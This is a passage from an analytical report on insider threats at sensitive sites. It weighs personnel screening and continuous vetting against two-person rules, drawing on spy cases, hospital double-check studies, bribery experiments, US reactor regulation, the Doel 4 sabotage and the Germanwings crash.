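All these checks assess a person at one moment, and nearly all known American spies seem to have taken their jobs without intending to spy. Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began spying in 1985, so no test in 1962 could have found a plan he did not yet have. Leonid Smirnov, too, had been a trusted employee for years before he stole any uranium.

Advocates of monitoring reply that insiders who become dangerous usually show warning signs first. Much of their case depends on one figure, 97 per cent, which researchers have garbled in repeating it.

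*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American organisations between 1996 and 2002. Before the sabotage, 80 per cent of the saboteurs had drawn attention through worrying or inappropriate behaviour. People at work had noticed in 97 per cent of those cases, or about 78 per cent of all the saboteurs. Schouten's figure of 97 per cent of all 49 is therefore too high.

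Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) report another figure of 97 per cent in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*. They examined 30 of the 49 cases and found that supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour by 29 of the 30 insiders. They chose those 30 because the files held enough information for their purposes, which probably raised the figure, since fuller files are more likely to mention odd behaviour. They warned that nobody could generalise from their cases with any confidence.

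Even 78 per cent is high, but both studies looked only at saboteurs. The behaviour they recorded included lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work, and Moore and his co-authors added mood swings, bad hygiene and breaking the dress code. Most offices have someone who behaves this way and will never sabotage anything.

A warning sign is useful if it is much rarer among harmless people than among dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 people in a workforce of 10,000 are dangerous and that eight of them argue with colleagues and turn up late. If one harmless employee in ten does the same, that is 999 people, and a manager who looks into everyone who does so will find one dangerous person in about every 126. Suppose instead that only one of the 10 talks about killing his colleagues for a cause, and that one harmless person in 10,000 does the same. The manager would look into two people, one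 of them dangerous. The second sign misses nine of the ten dangerous people, but an employer can act on it. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often harmless employees show such signs.

Shaw, Fischer and Rose drew on hundreds of insider cases for *Insider Risk Evaluation and Audit* (2009), written for a US Defense Department research centre. They believed that people move towards an attack in stages that others can see. But they admitted that, without controlled research, nobody knew whether people with every warning sign on their list were significantly more dangerous than people with none. They recommended using the signs to decide where to look, not to turn someone down for a job.

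The two findings are compatible. The histories of Ames and Smirnov are evidence against relying on initial screening. The sabotage cases suggest that an employer often has a later chance to notice a problem, but not that it could have distinguished the saboteur from other employees going through a difficult time.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Employers have also failed to act on signs much stronger than lateness. Nidal Hasan spent years telling fellow army doctors and his supervisors that suicide bombing was justified and that religious law came before the US Constitution. Bunn and Sagan list several reasons why nobody acted. Removing an officer was slow and involved a lot of paperwork. Hasan was about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political views would look like discrimination. That worry was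 reasonable, but his justification of violence was grounds for concern whatever his religion.

Sharif Mobley was just as open at the nuclear plants where he worked. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some members of his union that they were brothers, but that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but they may have taken it as a joke in bad taste. Mobley did no known harm at the plants, and police in Yemen arrested him two years after he left the last one, so a report in 2005 might not have turned up anything.

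Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, looked after computer systems for an intelligence unit and had a top secret clearance. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to a group of online friends. His supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop, and they later caught him reading more of it. Air Force investigators found that some people in the unit did not give security officials the full details because they feared an overreaction.

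Teixeira's earlier record also contained a warning. According to prosecutors, his school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and racial threats, and the local police refused him a firearms permit because of the incident. When he applied again, he cited his position of trust with the government in his favour. He was asking the police to rely on another organisation's check, as the counterterrorism team did with Hasan's glowing appraisals.

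In each case someone nearby had seen enough to ask questions, so a better test of character would have added little. Hasan's colleagues wanted to avoid trouble for themselves, while Teixeira's wanted to keep him out of trouble. People are more likely to report a colleague if they expect a measured response, but an organisation that treats everyone reported as a possible spy will find that difficult to promise.

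These cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous for what happened next. Nobody writes reports about the hundreds of employees who made a tasteless remark about holy war or read something they shouldn't have, and then retired without incident.

### Checking all the time

The US government uses continuous vetting to detect changes in people between five-yearly investigations. Computers regularly search official and commercial records for new information about everyone with a clearance. An arrest, a large unexplained debt or a suspicious foreign trip can produce an alert. Staff then check that the record is correct and belongs to the right person before anyone decides what to do.

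By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, several million people, in continuous vetting. The agency that runs the system says it often finds problems years before the next scheduled investigation would have. This helps when the problem is a drink-driving arrest or a gambling debt, because the person can get help sooner and a foreign intelligence service has less time to exploit the problem. But finding such problems earlier does not necessarily prevent betrayals, and there is no good way to count betrayals that did not happen.

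There have been about 200 convictions for spying since the Second World War, or roughly three a year. In 2009, 2.4 million people had access to classified information. An alert system that wrongly flagged only one in 100 of them each year would produce 24,000 false alerts annually. An agency that treated each alert as a possible spy would soon stop checking them, as the guards at Y-12 did with their alarms. If staff treat an alert as a reason for a conversation, most of the false alerts need not do any harm, and some will lead to useful help.

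Continuous vetting also detects only what reaches a database. Teixeira held a clearance throughout the months when he was posting secrets, and the system did not stop him, because looking at the wrong files and writing in a notebook do not create a police or credit record. His supervisors knew relevant information, and his employer's computer logs recorded more of it. Someone like Ames, who bought a house for more than half a million dollars in cash on a government salary, would be easier for automated checks to catch, though his colleagues could see his spending too.

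Employers can also monitor their computers for behaviour such as unusual downloads or searches unrelated to an employee's job. This overlaps with procedural control. If the computer blocks access to files an employee does not need, nobody has to judge why the employee tried to open them.

### What the checking costs

A strict check turns away good people, which does the most harm where experts are scarce, as in pathogen laboratories. The government checks applicants to these laboratories only after the laboratory has chosen them, and often after they have trained for years. If a rejected scientist would have developed a vaccine or spotted a safety problem, the check has made the public less safe. The National Research Council counted both the loss of essential staff and the loss of people who never apply because they fear a false result as threats to national security in their own right.

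Honesty questionnaires can also exclude the wrong people by penalizing candor. *Toward a Typology of Counterproductive Employees* sorted workers by the kinds of misconduct they admitted to. One group occasionally wasted time or missed work, but less than the average employee, and seldom did anything worse. Many honesty questionnaires ask about those lapses, so candid members of this group could fail while someone who lied about them passed.

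Health checks give people a reason to hide illness. The best evidence comes from pilots, who lose their income if they lose their medical certificate. A survey of 3,765 pilots, published in 2022 by William Hoffman and colleagues, found that 56 per cent had avoided medical care because they feared losing their certificate. About a quarter had withheld or misstated something on a health form. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower, but the problem is plainly common. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 had hidden his illness from the airline, and Ivins left his psychiatric history off his forms.

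The US government refuses or withdraws a security clearance solely for psychological reasons in only about five cases per 100,000. Someone who does not know how small the risk is may be frightened into avoiding a psychiatrist for years or lying on the form, and lying can itself lose them the job. Stricter medical checks could therefore make an organisation less safe, unless people who disclose an illness can usually keep working, or take paid leave and come back.

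Finally, testing can cause resentment and lower morale, even among people who pass. The council worried that loyal employees would work less well if a routine test might put them under suspicion at any time. It is harder to show that resentment leads anyone to sabotage, but the sabotage cases suggest that it may. Keeney and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a particular event or series of events, most often the loss of a job, a dispute with an employer, or a demotion or transfer. Revenge was a motive in 84 per cent. Shaw and his co-authors concluded that in many cases the way the employer intervened had increased the danger.

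A manager who spots a warning sign and fires the employee may therefore be providing the trigger. Employers can still dismiss dangerous people, but they should remove all their access before or at the moment they give the bad news. In 26 per cent of the sabotage cases, the attacker could still get in after leaving because the employer had not closed their access. One organisation disabled a dismissed system administrator's account but forgot about his remote connection and did not change the master password. He logged in after working hours and put the system out of action for three days.

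## Do two-person rules hold up in practice?

A two-person rule assumes that both people turn up, that the second watches what the first is doing, that they are not colluding or acting under threat, and that there is time to object. At the hypothetical site of 100 people, the rule cut the risk about sevenfold, but that calculation accounted only for recruitment and assumed the other conditions held. Spy agencies, hospitals, banks and nuclear plants have tested these assumptions, though rarely on purpose and mostly with much less at stake than a stolen bomb.

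### Unlocked racks at the NSA

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Defense Department auditors later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency responded with 40 security measures that it called "Secure-the-Net", including a two-person rule for its data centres and machine rooms.

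Congress wanted to know whether the measures had worked, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret, but the government released a redacted version a year later after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017). The auditors chose the seven measures they considered most important for controlling privileged access and visited four sites.

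The NSA had properly carried out two of the seven, counting its system administrators and sorting them into tiers with different levels of access. It had partly carried out the two-person rule and two-stage authentication for administrators. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to monitor what privileged users did, reduce their number, and allow fewer people to move data on removable media.

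At three of the four sites, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the rooms that the two-person rule was meant to protect. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys and did not oversee the people inside closely enough. Requiring two people at the door achieves less if anyone admitted for one job can also reach equipment unrelated to it.

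The NSA also had trouble working out whom its rules covered. Before the leak, it tracked its privileged users in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. A similar list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In 2013 the agency withdrew privileged access from many users and made them reapply. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators, but the auditors found that the number of privileged users rose steadily once people started to reapply.

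In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors said some of these were only partly done. The agency replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and called this "a good news story". It said it had acted urgently after the leak and that nobody could remove the risk altogether. The auditors accepted the last point but did not change their findings.

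The four sites were not a random sample, and redactions hide much of the detail, so the report doesn't show how often one person got into a machine room alone. Few employers could have had better reasons to get the rule right than the NSA, which had suffered a famous breach and faced a deadline from its director and scrutiny from Congress, but the racks were still open three years later.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

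Partial compliance still helps against honest mistakes, which do harm only if they happen during a lapse, but an insider can wait for a lapse. If a two-person rule lapses on one working day in 100, someone who works 250 days a year has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one lapse within a year. RAND's 1990 study of insider crime, as Bunn and Sagan report it, repeatedly found that insiders succeeded because they had noticed a security weakness.

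David Learned Dale did much the same at a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina in 1979. He worked the day shift in a laboratory and had no access to the uranium store next door. Camp and Williams describe how he came in with the night shift, exploited known flaws in the access controls and found the door to the store unlocked. He left with uranium in his car.

Bunn and Sagan found lapses even among people whose whole job was security. In both the United States and Russia, nuclear guards have slept on duty, patrolled with unloaded guns, and switched off intrusion detectors when they tired of false alarms. The guns were apparently left unloaded because shift managers wanted to avoid accidental shots during their shifts. Before the attacks of September 2001, an inspector at one American site found a guard who had slept for more than half an hour, but the incident was not counted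 as serious because no attack was under way.

Bunn and Sagan attribute lapses in following security rules at nuclear plants mostly to incentives, though they do not think plants routinely ignore the rules. Following a security procedure takes time away from work that might earn a promotion. Friendship, family ties and union solidarity also make it awkward to insist on a rule, and a two-person rule requires someone to insist on it face to face with a colleague.

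Organisations can bend the rule in a crisis. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how the US Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom, Montana, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The safeguards against an unauthorised launch were designed for more than one launch control centre, but only one was ready. The crews improvised, and an officer later recalled that he could have launched on his own. No unauthorised launch took place, and the officers were trying to defend their country, but the rule had no practical effect for a time when tension was at its highest.

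### The second nurse

The best measurements of whether the second person actually checks come from hospitals, where nurses give enough medicines for researchers to count the errors. Children's hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. In an independent check, each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and the dose. In a "primed" check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the answer, such as by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

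For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. They recorded what kind of check the nurses did. A reviewer who did not know which kind of check the nurses had done then compared each dose with the patient's medical record to find errors.

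| | Hospital required a double check | Double check was optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that nurses double-checked | 3,332 (94%) | 416 (26%) |
| Odds of an error with a double check | 11% lower | 29% lower |
| Plausible range for that difference | 35% lower to 21% higher | 5% to 46% lower |

Compliance was excellent by the NSA's standards, but only 36 of the required checks, covering 1 per cent of the doses, were independent. Nearly all the others were primed, and the primed checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors or their potential severity.

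The study can't rule out a modest benefit from the required check. Nurses skipped or did not finish it for only 231 doses, so the comparison group was small and the range of plausible results was wide. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independent checks work.

The results for optional checks are more encouraging, since nurses who double-checked when they did not have to made fewer and less serious errors. They may have asked for a colleague because they had a real doubt, which gave them a reason to look carefully. They may instead have been more careful nurses or had quieter shifts, and an observational study cannot separate these explanations. If the first explanation is right, a second person helps most when someone wants to be checked, so the finding offers little reassurance to an employer worried about sabotage.

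Nurses have explained why required checks become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observations and interviews with staff on children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". The wards required two signatures, and nurses had found the quickest way to supply them. One said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That assumption was probably correct nearly every time, which is why the habit is hard to break.

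Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 publications on why nurses skip or weaken double checks. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms contribute, and sometimes no second nurse is available. Earlier research they discuss found that two checkers may each rely on the other, and that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior colleague. Compliance with required double checks varied from about half of doses to nearly all of them.

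A second check can work when people do it properly. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs in a simulated emergency, and the pairs noticed more errors. According to NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019), the improvement was clear when the nurse had the wrong vial, but too small to rule out chance for a harder error, a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight. People in a simulation know they are being tested, so the result probably shows how well a second check can work at its best rather than how well it works on a busy ward.

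The evidence as a whole is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies and judged them insufficient to show that double checks reduce errors or harm. A March 2026 trial report, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, began by noting that no empirical evidence had shown independent double checks to be better than a check by one nurse.

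The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that good studies were lacking, but still recommended using double checks judiciously. That is reasonable, since a shortage of evidence that double checks work is not evidence that they fail. The shortage does make it harder to justify requiring them for every routine dose.

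These studies are about honest mistakes. A primed check is even weaker against malice, because the person who supplies the answer is the one who needs checking. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. By that definition, a colleague who agrees with what he has just heard has not checked anything. The US Energy Department's nuclear weapons teams have a second source in their approved written procedures, whereas Bruce Ivins's technicians grew anthrax for him with only his word that he needed it.

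Employers often use seals in place of a second person, but seals have the same weakness. The testers who defeated all 120 types only had to get past the usual inspections.

### When both people want the same thing

Two people who check each other conscientiously can still decide to commit a crime together. RAND found that about 10 per cent of insider crimes were conspiracies, so a two-person rule that stopped everyone who acted alone would have prevented roughly nine-tenths of the crimes at most. The real share would have been lower, because some of those people would have found a partner. The 10 per cent figure does not measure how likely a colleague is to agree to help. Guards, who often enforce such rules, were responsible for 41 per cent of the insider thefts.

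RAND's researchers studied ordinary crimes, so the most relevant nuclear case is the 1998 plot to steal uranium from a Russian weapons facility. The public accounts come from officials with an interest in how the case looked. The FSB, Russia's security service, announced the plot and took credit for foiling it. The atomic energy ministry's head of material accounting later said a little more. Neither identified the material, and Matthew Bunn learned what it was from another ministry official in 2000. The case shows that several insiders were willing to try, but not whether a two-person rule hindered them or how the FSB found out.

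A theft at another Russian plant, Elektrokhimpribor, is better documented. Camp and Williams describe a group that included the director of stable isotope production, the deputy head of finance, and several engineers, chemists and technicians. They diverted 5 to 10 per cent of an isotope solution and hid the loss. Other workers knew but did not report it, saying there was no other way to make money.

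A second signature would have added little protection there, because the director or one of his partners could have supplied it. The collapse of the Soviet economy had also put everyone at the plant under the same pressure. A two-person rule works best when the two people's temptations are unrelated, but low pay or a hated manager can tempt a whole department at once.

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take part in a transaction, reduces corruption. Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* describes it, along with staff rotation, as one of the most prominent anti-bribery measures listed by international bodies such as the OECD and Transparency International. The study used a standard bribery game in which one player can offer money to an official, who can return the favour at other people's expense.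 Corruption increased when a pair made the decision instead of one person.

One possible reason is that a bribe depends on trust, since neither side can go to court if the other cheats. A pair can talk themselves into trusting the briber, and each can feel less responsible for the result. Schickora recorded the messages team members sent each other, which are a better guide to their reasoning than their final choices alone.

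Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the bribers, so two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced the amount they offered in bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which corruption fell.

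Three small experiments are weak evidence, and the players were dividing modest sums with little to fear. Someone asked to help sabotage a reactor has far better reasons to refuse, including the risk of dying. The results are more relevant to theft, in which both partners can profit and may persuade themselves that nobody will get hurt. They also suggest that the figures for the invented site may be too optimistic, because those figures assumed that a lone insider recruits a partner one time in ten. If it were one time in two, the two-person rule would cut the risk only roughly in half, from 9.5 to 5.0 per cent, instead of sevenfold.

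### Two managers, two families

The thieves who robbed the Northern Bank in 2004 defeated its two-person rule by taking two managers' families hostage. If the courts were right, the thieves did not have to corrupt anyone. They arrived at the managers' homes dressed as policemen, according to Bunn and Sagan. Police suspected the Provisional IRA, the largest armed republican group in Northern Ireland.

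Prosecutors claimed that the kidnapping of one family, Chris Ward's, was a sham. A court acquitted him in 2008, so the case should count as coercion rather than collusion. But investigators spent years on the question, because a manager protecting his family does the same things at the vault as one robbing his employer. If an employer treats every coerced employee as a suspect, the next one has a reason to keep quiet, but if it never questions claims of coercion, dishonest employees have a ready excuse.

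Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 RAND study of major crimes, which found that taking hostages or making threats frequently succeeds in forcing an insider to cooperate. They also mention that Chechen armed groups often kidnapped people to make their relatives carry out particular acts. No bank or other employer can expect parents to put a vault before their children, so a security plan that depends on this is a bad one.

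The rule did make the robbery harder, because holding two households at once takes more people and carries a greater risk that a neighbour notices or a hostage escapes. Requiring a third manager would have made it only slightly harder for a gang that already knew whom to target. The missile crews are better protected because a launch also needs a vote from outside the crew.

### When there is no time to object

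A two-person rule may make the act physically impossible without both people, as the Minuteman's two keys do, or it may only put a witness in the room, who has to notice what is wrong, believe it and do something about it. A witness is useful only if all this takes less time than the act.

Theft and spying usually take long enough for a second person to intervene. Snowden took documents over about nine months. Leonid Smirnov took uranium from the Luch plant in small amounts, and Camp and Williams report that he did it while his colleagues were out of the room. They had not been checking him, but he evidently thought he could not steal while they were there. A rule that kept one of them in the room might have prevented the theft.

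Glenn Michael Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, later worked as a reservist at a top secret naval facility. He came in at odd times, when fewer people would notice him, and the facility kept no record of who came and went. Camp and Williams think that a two-person rule for highly classified material would have helped. A witness would have had many chances to notice something wrong, but Souther's colleagues saw his odd hours, unexplained money and suspicious foreign travel over nearly a decade in the Navy, and none of them reported him.

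Violence can be over in seconds, before a second person can intervene. Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful regional official and brother of the Afghan president, died in 2011 when his principal bodyguard, whom the family had trusted for seven years, shot him. Nidal Hasan killed people at Fort Hood even though he was surrounded by people trained to fight. When one person can quickly do something irreversible, a witness is mainly useful before the act begins, because the witness might notice a colleague behaving strangely or make that colleague think twice.

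The same distinction applies to a locked cockpit, where airlines and regulators had to decide whether a flight attendant could do anything to stop a pilot determined to crash. It also applies to computers. Software can delete or send a file faster than anyone can read the command, so a supervisor watching the screen will always be too late to stop it. Multi-party authorisation avoids this problem by requiring approvals before the command runs.

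### Making the rule stronger

An employer can make a two-person rule harder to defeat by choosing the pairs at random, giving the two people different bosses, or having a machine enforce the rule. These changes help with different failures. The ratings below are rough judgements from the cases and studies above, not measurements.

| Failure | Random pairing | Separate bosses | Enforcement by machine |
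|---|---|---|---|
| People skip the rule | Little help | Some help | Strong |
| The second person does not check | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| The two collude | Some help | Some help | Little help |
| Someone coerces both | Strong, if the choice comes late | Little help | Little help |
| One acts too fast | Little help | Little help | Strong, if the act needs both people |

Random pairing works much better against kidnappers than against patient conspirators. Suppose that 20 people are qualified to open a vault and a computer picks two of them each morning. If a gang seizes the families of two employees overnight, there is only a one in 190 chance that the computer will pick those two. Two employees who have agreed to steal can wait, and over 250 working days they have a 73 per cent chance of being on duty together at least once. With 100 qualified people the chance falls to about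 5 per cent, although a larger group is also more likely to contain dangerous people. Many workplaces could not use random pairing, because only two or three people know how to do the job.

Giving the two people separate bosses helps when one might be reluctant to challenge a superior. A junior nurse may not want to question a senior one, and a technician at Elektrokhimpribor would have had to report his own director. If the second person answers to somebody else, objecting is less risky, and a manager who wants the work done quickly cannot order both people to skip the check. IANA applies this idea to the internet's root key by choosing its crypto officers from outside its own staff. Outsiders still have to understand what they are watching, and people with that knowledge are harder to find in a small specialist field.

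Machines are best at ensuring that the second person is present. Fatigue, friendship and deadlines don't affect a lock that requires two badges, and such a lock would have protected the NSA's server racks better than a policy. Zhao and colleagues report that hospital systems that use barcodes to record and audit two-person checks improved compliance. But only four of the 14 publications they reviewed tested any remedy, and the evaluations were limited.

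A machine that checks two badges cannot detect whether the second person is paying attention. Requiring each person to enter what they see before either sees the other's answer would make the two checks independent. The machine also depends on the people who maintain it. The improvised launch arrangements of 1962 and the missile code allegedly set to eight zeros were both the work of people who were supposed to keep the safeguards in place.

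Westbrook and colleagues found that double-checking a dose took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 without. Together, these figures suggest that a hospital would spend about 124 hours on checking to avoid one error, and most errors do no lasting harm. This is only a rough guide because the studies counted errors differently, but it explains why the older study's researchers doubted that the difference mattered to patients.

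The cost of a two-person rule is easier to justify when a single failure could kill thousands and the dangerous work takes up only a small part of the week. The Army would have needed less than one person's working week to have a qualified colleague sit with Bruce Ivins through all his late hours in September 2001, about 31 in total.

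## What happened when reactors, airlines and pathogen laboratories changed their rules

The regulators of reactors, airlines and pathogen laboratories have each had to decide whether to require a second person beside a worker or to screen the worker more closely. They chose differently, and some later changed their minds, so their history is the closest thing to a test of the two approaches. It is a weak test because disasters are rare and regulators usually change several things at once.

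### Reactors: who may enter a vital area

Bunn and Sagan report that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors in the United States, counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980. The staff attributed most of them to insiders. None of the acts damaged a reactor core.

American nuclear plants have three security zones (Congressional Research Service, 2008). An outer buffer surrounds a "protected area", which is open only to some employees and to monitored visitors. Inside that are the "vital areas", which hold the equipment that keeps the core safe and have further barriers and access requirements. The argument from about 1977 to 1991 was over whether anyone should be allowed to enter a vital area alone, and what should qualify them to do so.

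A two-person rule would have settled the second question, but it would have required many more employees. Operators make rounds of the vital areas day and night, and keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays, sickness and training. A plant with several operators on their rounds at once would need several times that number.

The alternative was to screen people, and in 1977 the NRC proposed a government clearance programme. Its higher level would require a full background investigation for anyone who needed unescorted access to vital areas or to special nuclear material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that could be used in a bomb. The commissioners conceded that clearances would not entirely solve the insider problem, but believed from experience that they substantially reduced the risk of conspiracies.

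The resulting clearance rule covers sites with large amounts of bomb-usable material. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, it applies to guards, alarm-station staff, managers who could alter security procedures, and anyone who can reach the material or a vital area unescorted. It is meant to cover every job in which one person could commit theft or sabotage alone, with an uncleared accomplice, or by ordering or coercing a subordinate. A footnote adds that the clearance does not change a separate requirement for ways of observing people, so the commission required both clearance and observation for the most dangerous material.

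Rules for ordinary power reactors took much longer. An index of the NRC file on the "insider safeguards rules" lists a February 1984 memo urging the commissioners to publish either of two drafts, because plants needed more protection against insiders and a common standard. In June 1985 another memo still recommended continuing the work.

The rule finally appeared in 1991 and relied on screening. The guide that the NRC (1991) issued with it describes three parts, each meant to make up for what the others miss:

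- A background investigation looks for past actions that bear on trustworthiness.
- A psychological assessment considers whether any characteristic it finds might affect reliability.
- Behaviour observation looks for changes in people who already have access.

NRC's *Access authorization program for nuclear power plants* describes its aim as "high assurance" that people with unescorted access were reliable and would not commit sabotage. That is hard to defend for background checks and psychological tests, given the earlier arithmetic on rare threats. It is easier to defend for observation, because the person has already started behaving differently by the time anyone looks.

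### Locked doors in an emergency

The objections to two-person rules concerned safety as well as cost. Operators sometimes have to reach a pump or valve within minutes, and every lock or wait for a second person delays them. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost all the water that feeds its steam generators. Operators ran to the pump rooms, unlocked what they needed and restarted equipment by hand in time, but the investigators noted that locked doors and valves could have seriously hampered them.

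The NRC had already set up a committee on conflicts between security and safety, and it changed the rules in 1986. Plants had to review their security plans regularly for effects on safety and make sure that operators could get to vital equipment promptly. A 1987 letter covered issuing keys for vital areas to operations staff. By 1995 almost all plants were complying with the guidance, according to the NRC's review of the issue.

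Giving operators keys helps them respond to an accident but makes sabotage easier, because the people who know best which valve matters can now reach it alone at any hour. A regulator could instead require pairs in normal times and waive the rule in an emergency, but then a saboteur who wants to work alone has a reason to start a small emergency first. Door alarms avoid some of this, since an operator can go in at once and somebody else will know about it, but they don't protect against an act that takes ten seconds.

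Screening also gave the industry an argument for relaxing access controls. The NRC files include a request for a new analysis of whether security rules harmed safety. The requester said the proposed insider rule already contained trade-offs that might weaken control over who entered vital areas. After the 1991 rule took effect, NRC staff reviewed the insider requirements and found that they did not harm plant safety. The staff still recommended reducing or deleting some of them, because they thought these were only marginally effective and that the new access rule and the drug-testing rule gave additional confidence in the workforce.

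The industry's body, then called NUMARC, wanted to go further and replace several physical protection requirements with its own strategy. An NRC staff paper records NUMARC's argument that criminal history checks, drug testing and behaviour observation strengthened protection against insiders. In 1996 the commissioners let the staff go ahead with six more changes. Three of them, as the NRC listed them, concerned access lists, door locking and key control for vital areas.

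Each change may have been reasonable, but together they look like the complacency that the National Research Council warned employers about. The staff were confident because the screening rules existed, but nobody had measured how many would-be saboteurs the rules kept out.

### The rules today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reversed direction after the attacks of September 2001. Within three days it told plants to pay closer attention to who had access, according to its *Access Authorization*, and it repeated the advice in October. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) updated the regulations and gave existing plants until March 2010 to comply.

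Each plant must now run an insider mitigation programme that combines access checks, drug and alcohol testing, computer security and physical protection. The NRC's guide, *Insider Mitigation Program*, describes one acceptable way to do this. People in the most sensitive jobs, including reactor operators, armed guards and those who grant access to others, must repeat their psychological assessment and their criminal and credit checks every three years. Other staff have a lighter review every five years.

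Applicants for unescorted access undergo an FBI criminal history review, a psychological assessment, checks on work, education and credit, and drug and alcohol tests, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. After that, colleagues and supervisors are trained to look for unusual behaviour and report it at once. Sharif Mobley's colleagues at the plants where he worked heard him talk about holy war and apparently said nothing, so this last layer depends heavily on whether colleagues report what they hear.

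A few months after Edward Snowden's leak, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (2013) that the commission was "still out of step" on insiders. He argued that guards and gates are useless if someone with bad intentions gets unrestricted access under false pretences, or if terrorists recruit a person who already has it.

No American reactor has had a sabotage disaster since the 1991 rule, but none had one before it either, so this is little evidence that the rule worked. A fall in lesser sabotage would be better evidence, but the count of 32 acts included construction sites, and American utilities had nearly stopped building reactors by the early 1990s. A fall could therefore reflect the loss of the large temporary construction workforces instead of the effect of the rule.

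All of this screening was in place at San Onofre in 2012, when staff found engine coolant in the oil of an emergency diesel generator. The reactor was shut down at the time. The coolant would have made the generator fail if the plant had lost outside power. Bunn and Sagan report that the internal investigation found evidence of potential tampering, but not proof.

### Doel, 2014

A clearer case occurred in Belgium on 5 August 2014, when somebody opened a valve at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp, and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The valve was meant for emptying the system quickly in a fire. The turbine ran dry and overheated, and the reactor shut down automatically. Repairs kept it out of service until December and cost the operator, Electrabel, well over 100 million euros.

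Dozens of people could have reached the valve at Doel, and years of investigation produced no conviction. Police also learned that a contractor with a security clearance, who had inspected welds at the plant, had left in 2012 to fight for jihadists in Syria. He left long before the sabotage, and nobody has linked him to it. The decision to clear him may well have been correct at the time.

Electrabel responded mostly with procedural changes. It added cameras, tightened access and required people to enter certain sensitive areas in pairs. This made sense because the saboteur had not been identified. They might still have been on the payroll and had presumably passed the plant's checks, so only measures that applied to everyone were sure to apply to them.

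The case also shows a limit to protecting only the most dangerous places. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of a power station, and a two-person rule for only the safety equipment around the reactor would not have covered the valve. The automatic shutdown prevented anything worse, and it works the same way whether the cause is sabotage or a broken pipe.

There has been no publicly known second sabotage of this kind at Doel. Because there was only one event and several measures were introduced together, nobody can say whether working in pairs, the cameras or the saboteur's departure explains this.

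### One pilot and a locked door

To keep hijackers out, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001. A crew member outside could enter an emergency code to open the door if both pilots collapsed, but a pilot inside could override the code in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain buzzed, knocked, shouted and finally tried to break the door down. After a descent of about ten minutes, the plane crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

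In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner, LAM flight 470, had already locked out his co-pilot and flown the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. European regulators did not change their advice on cockpits in response.

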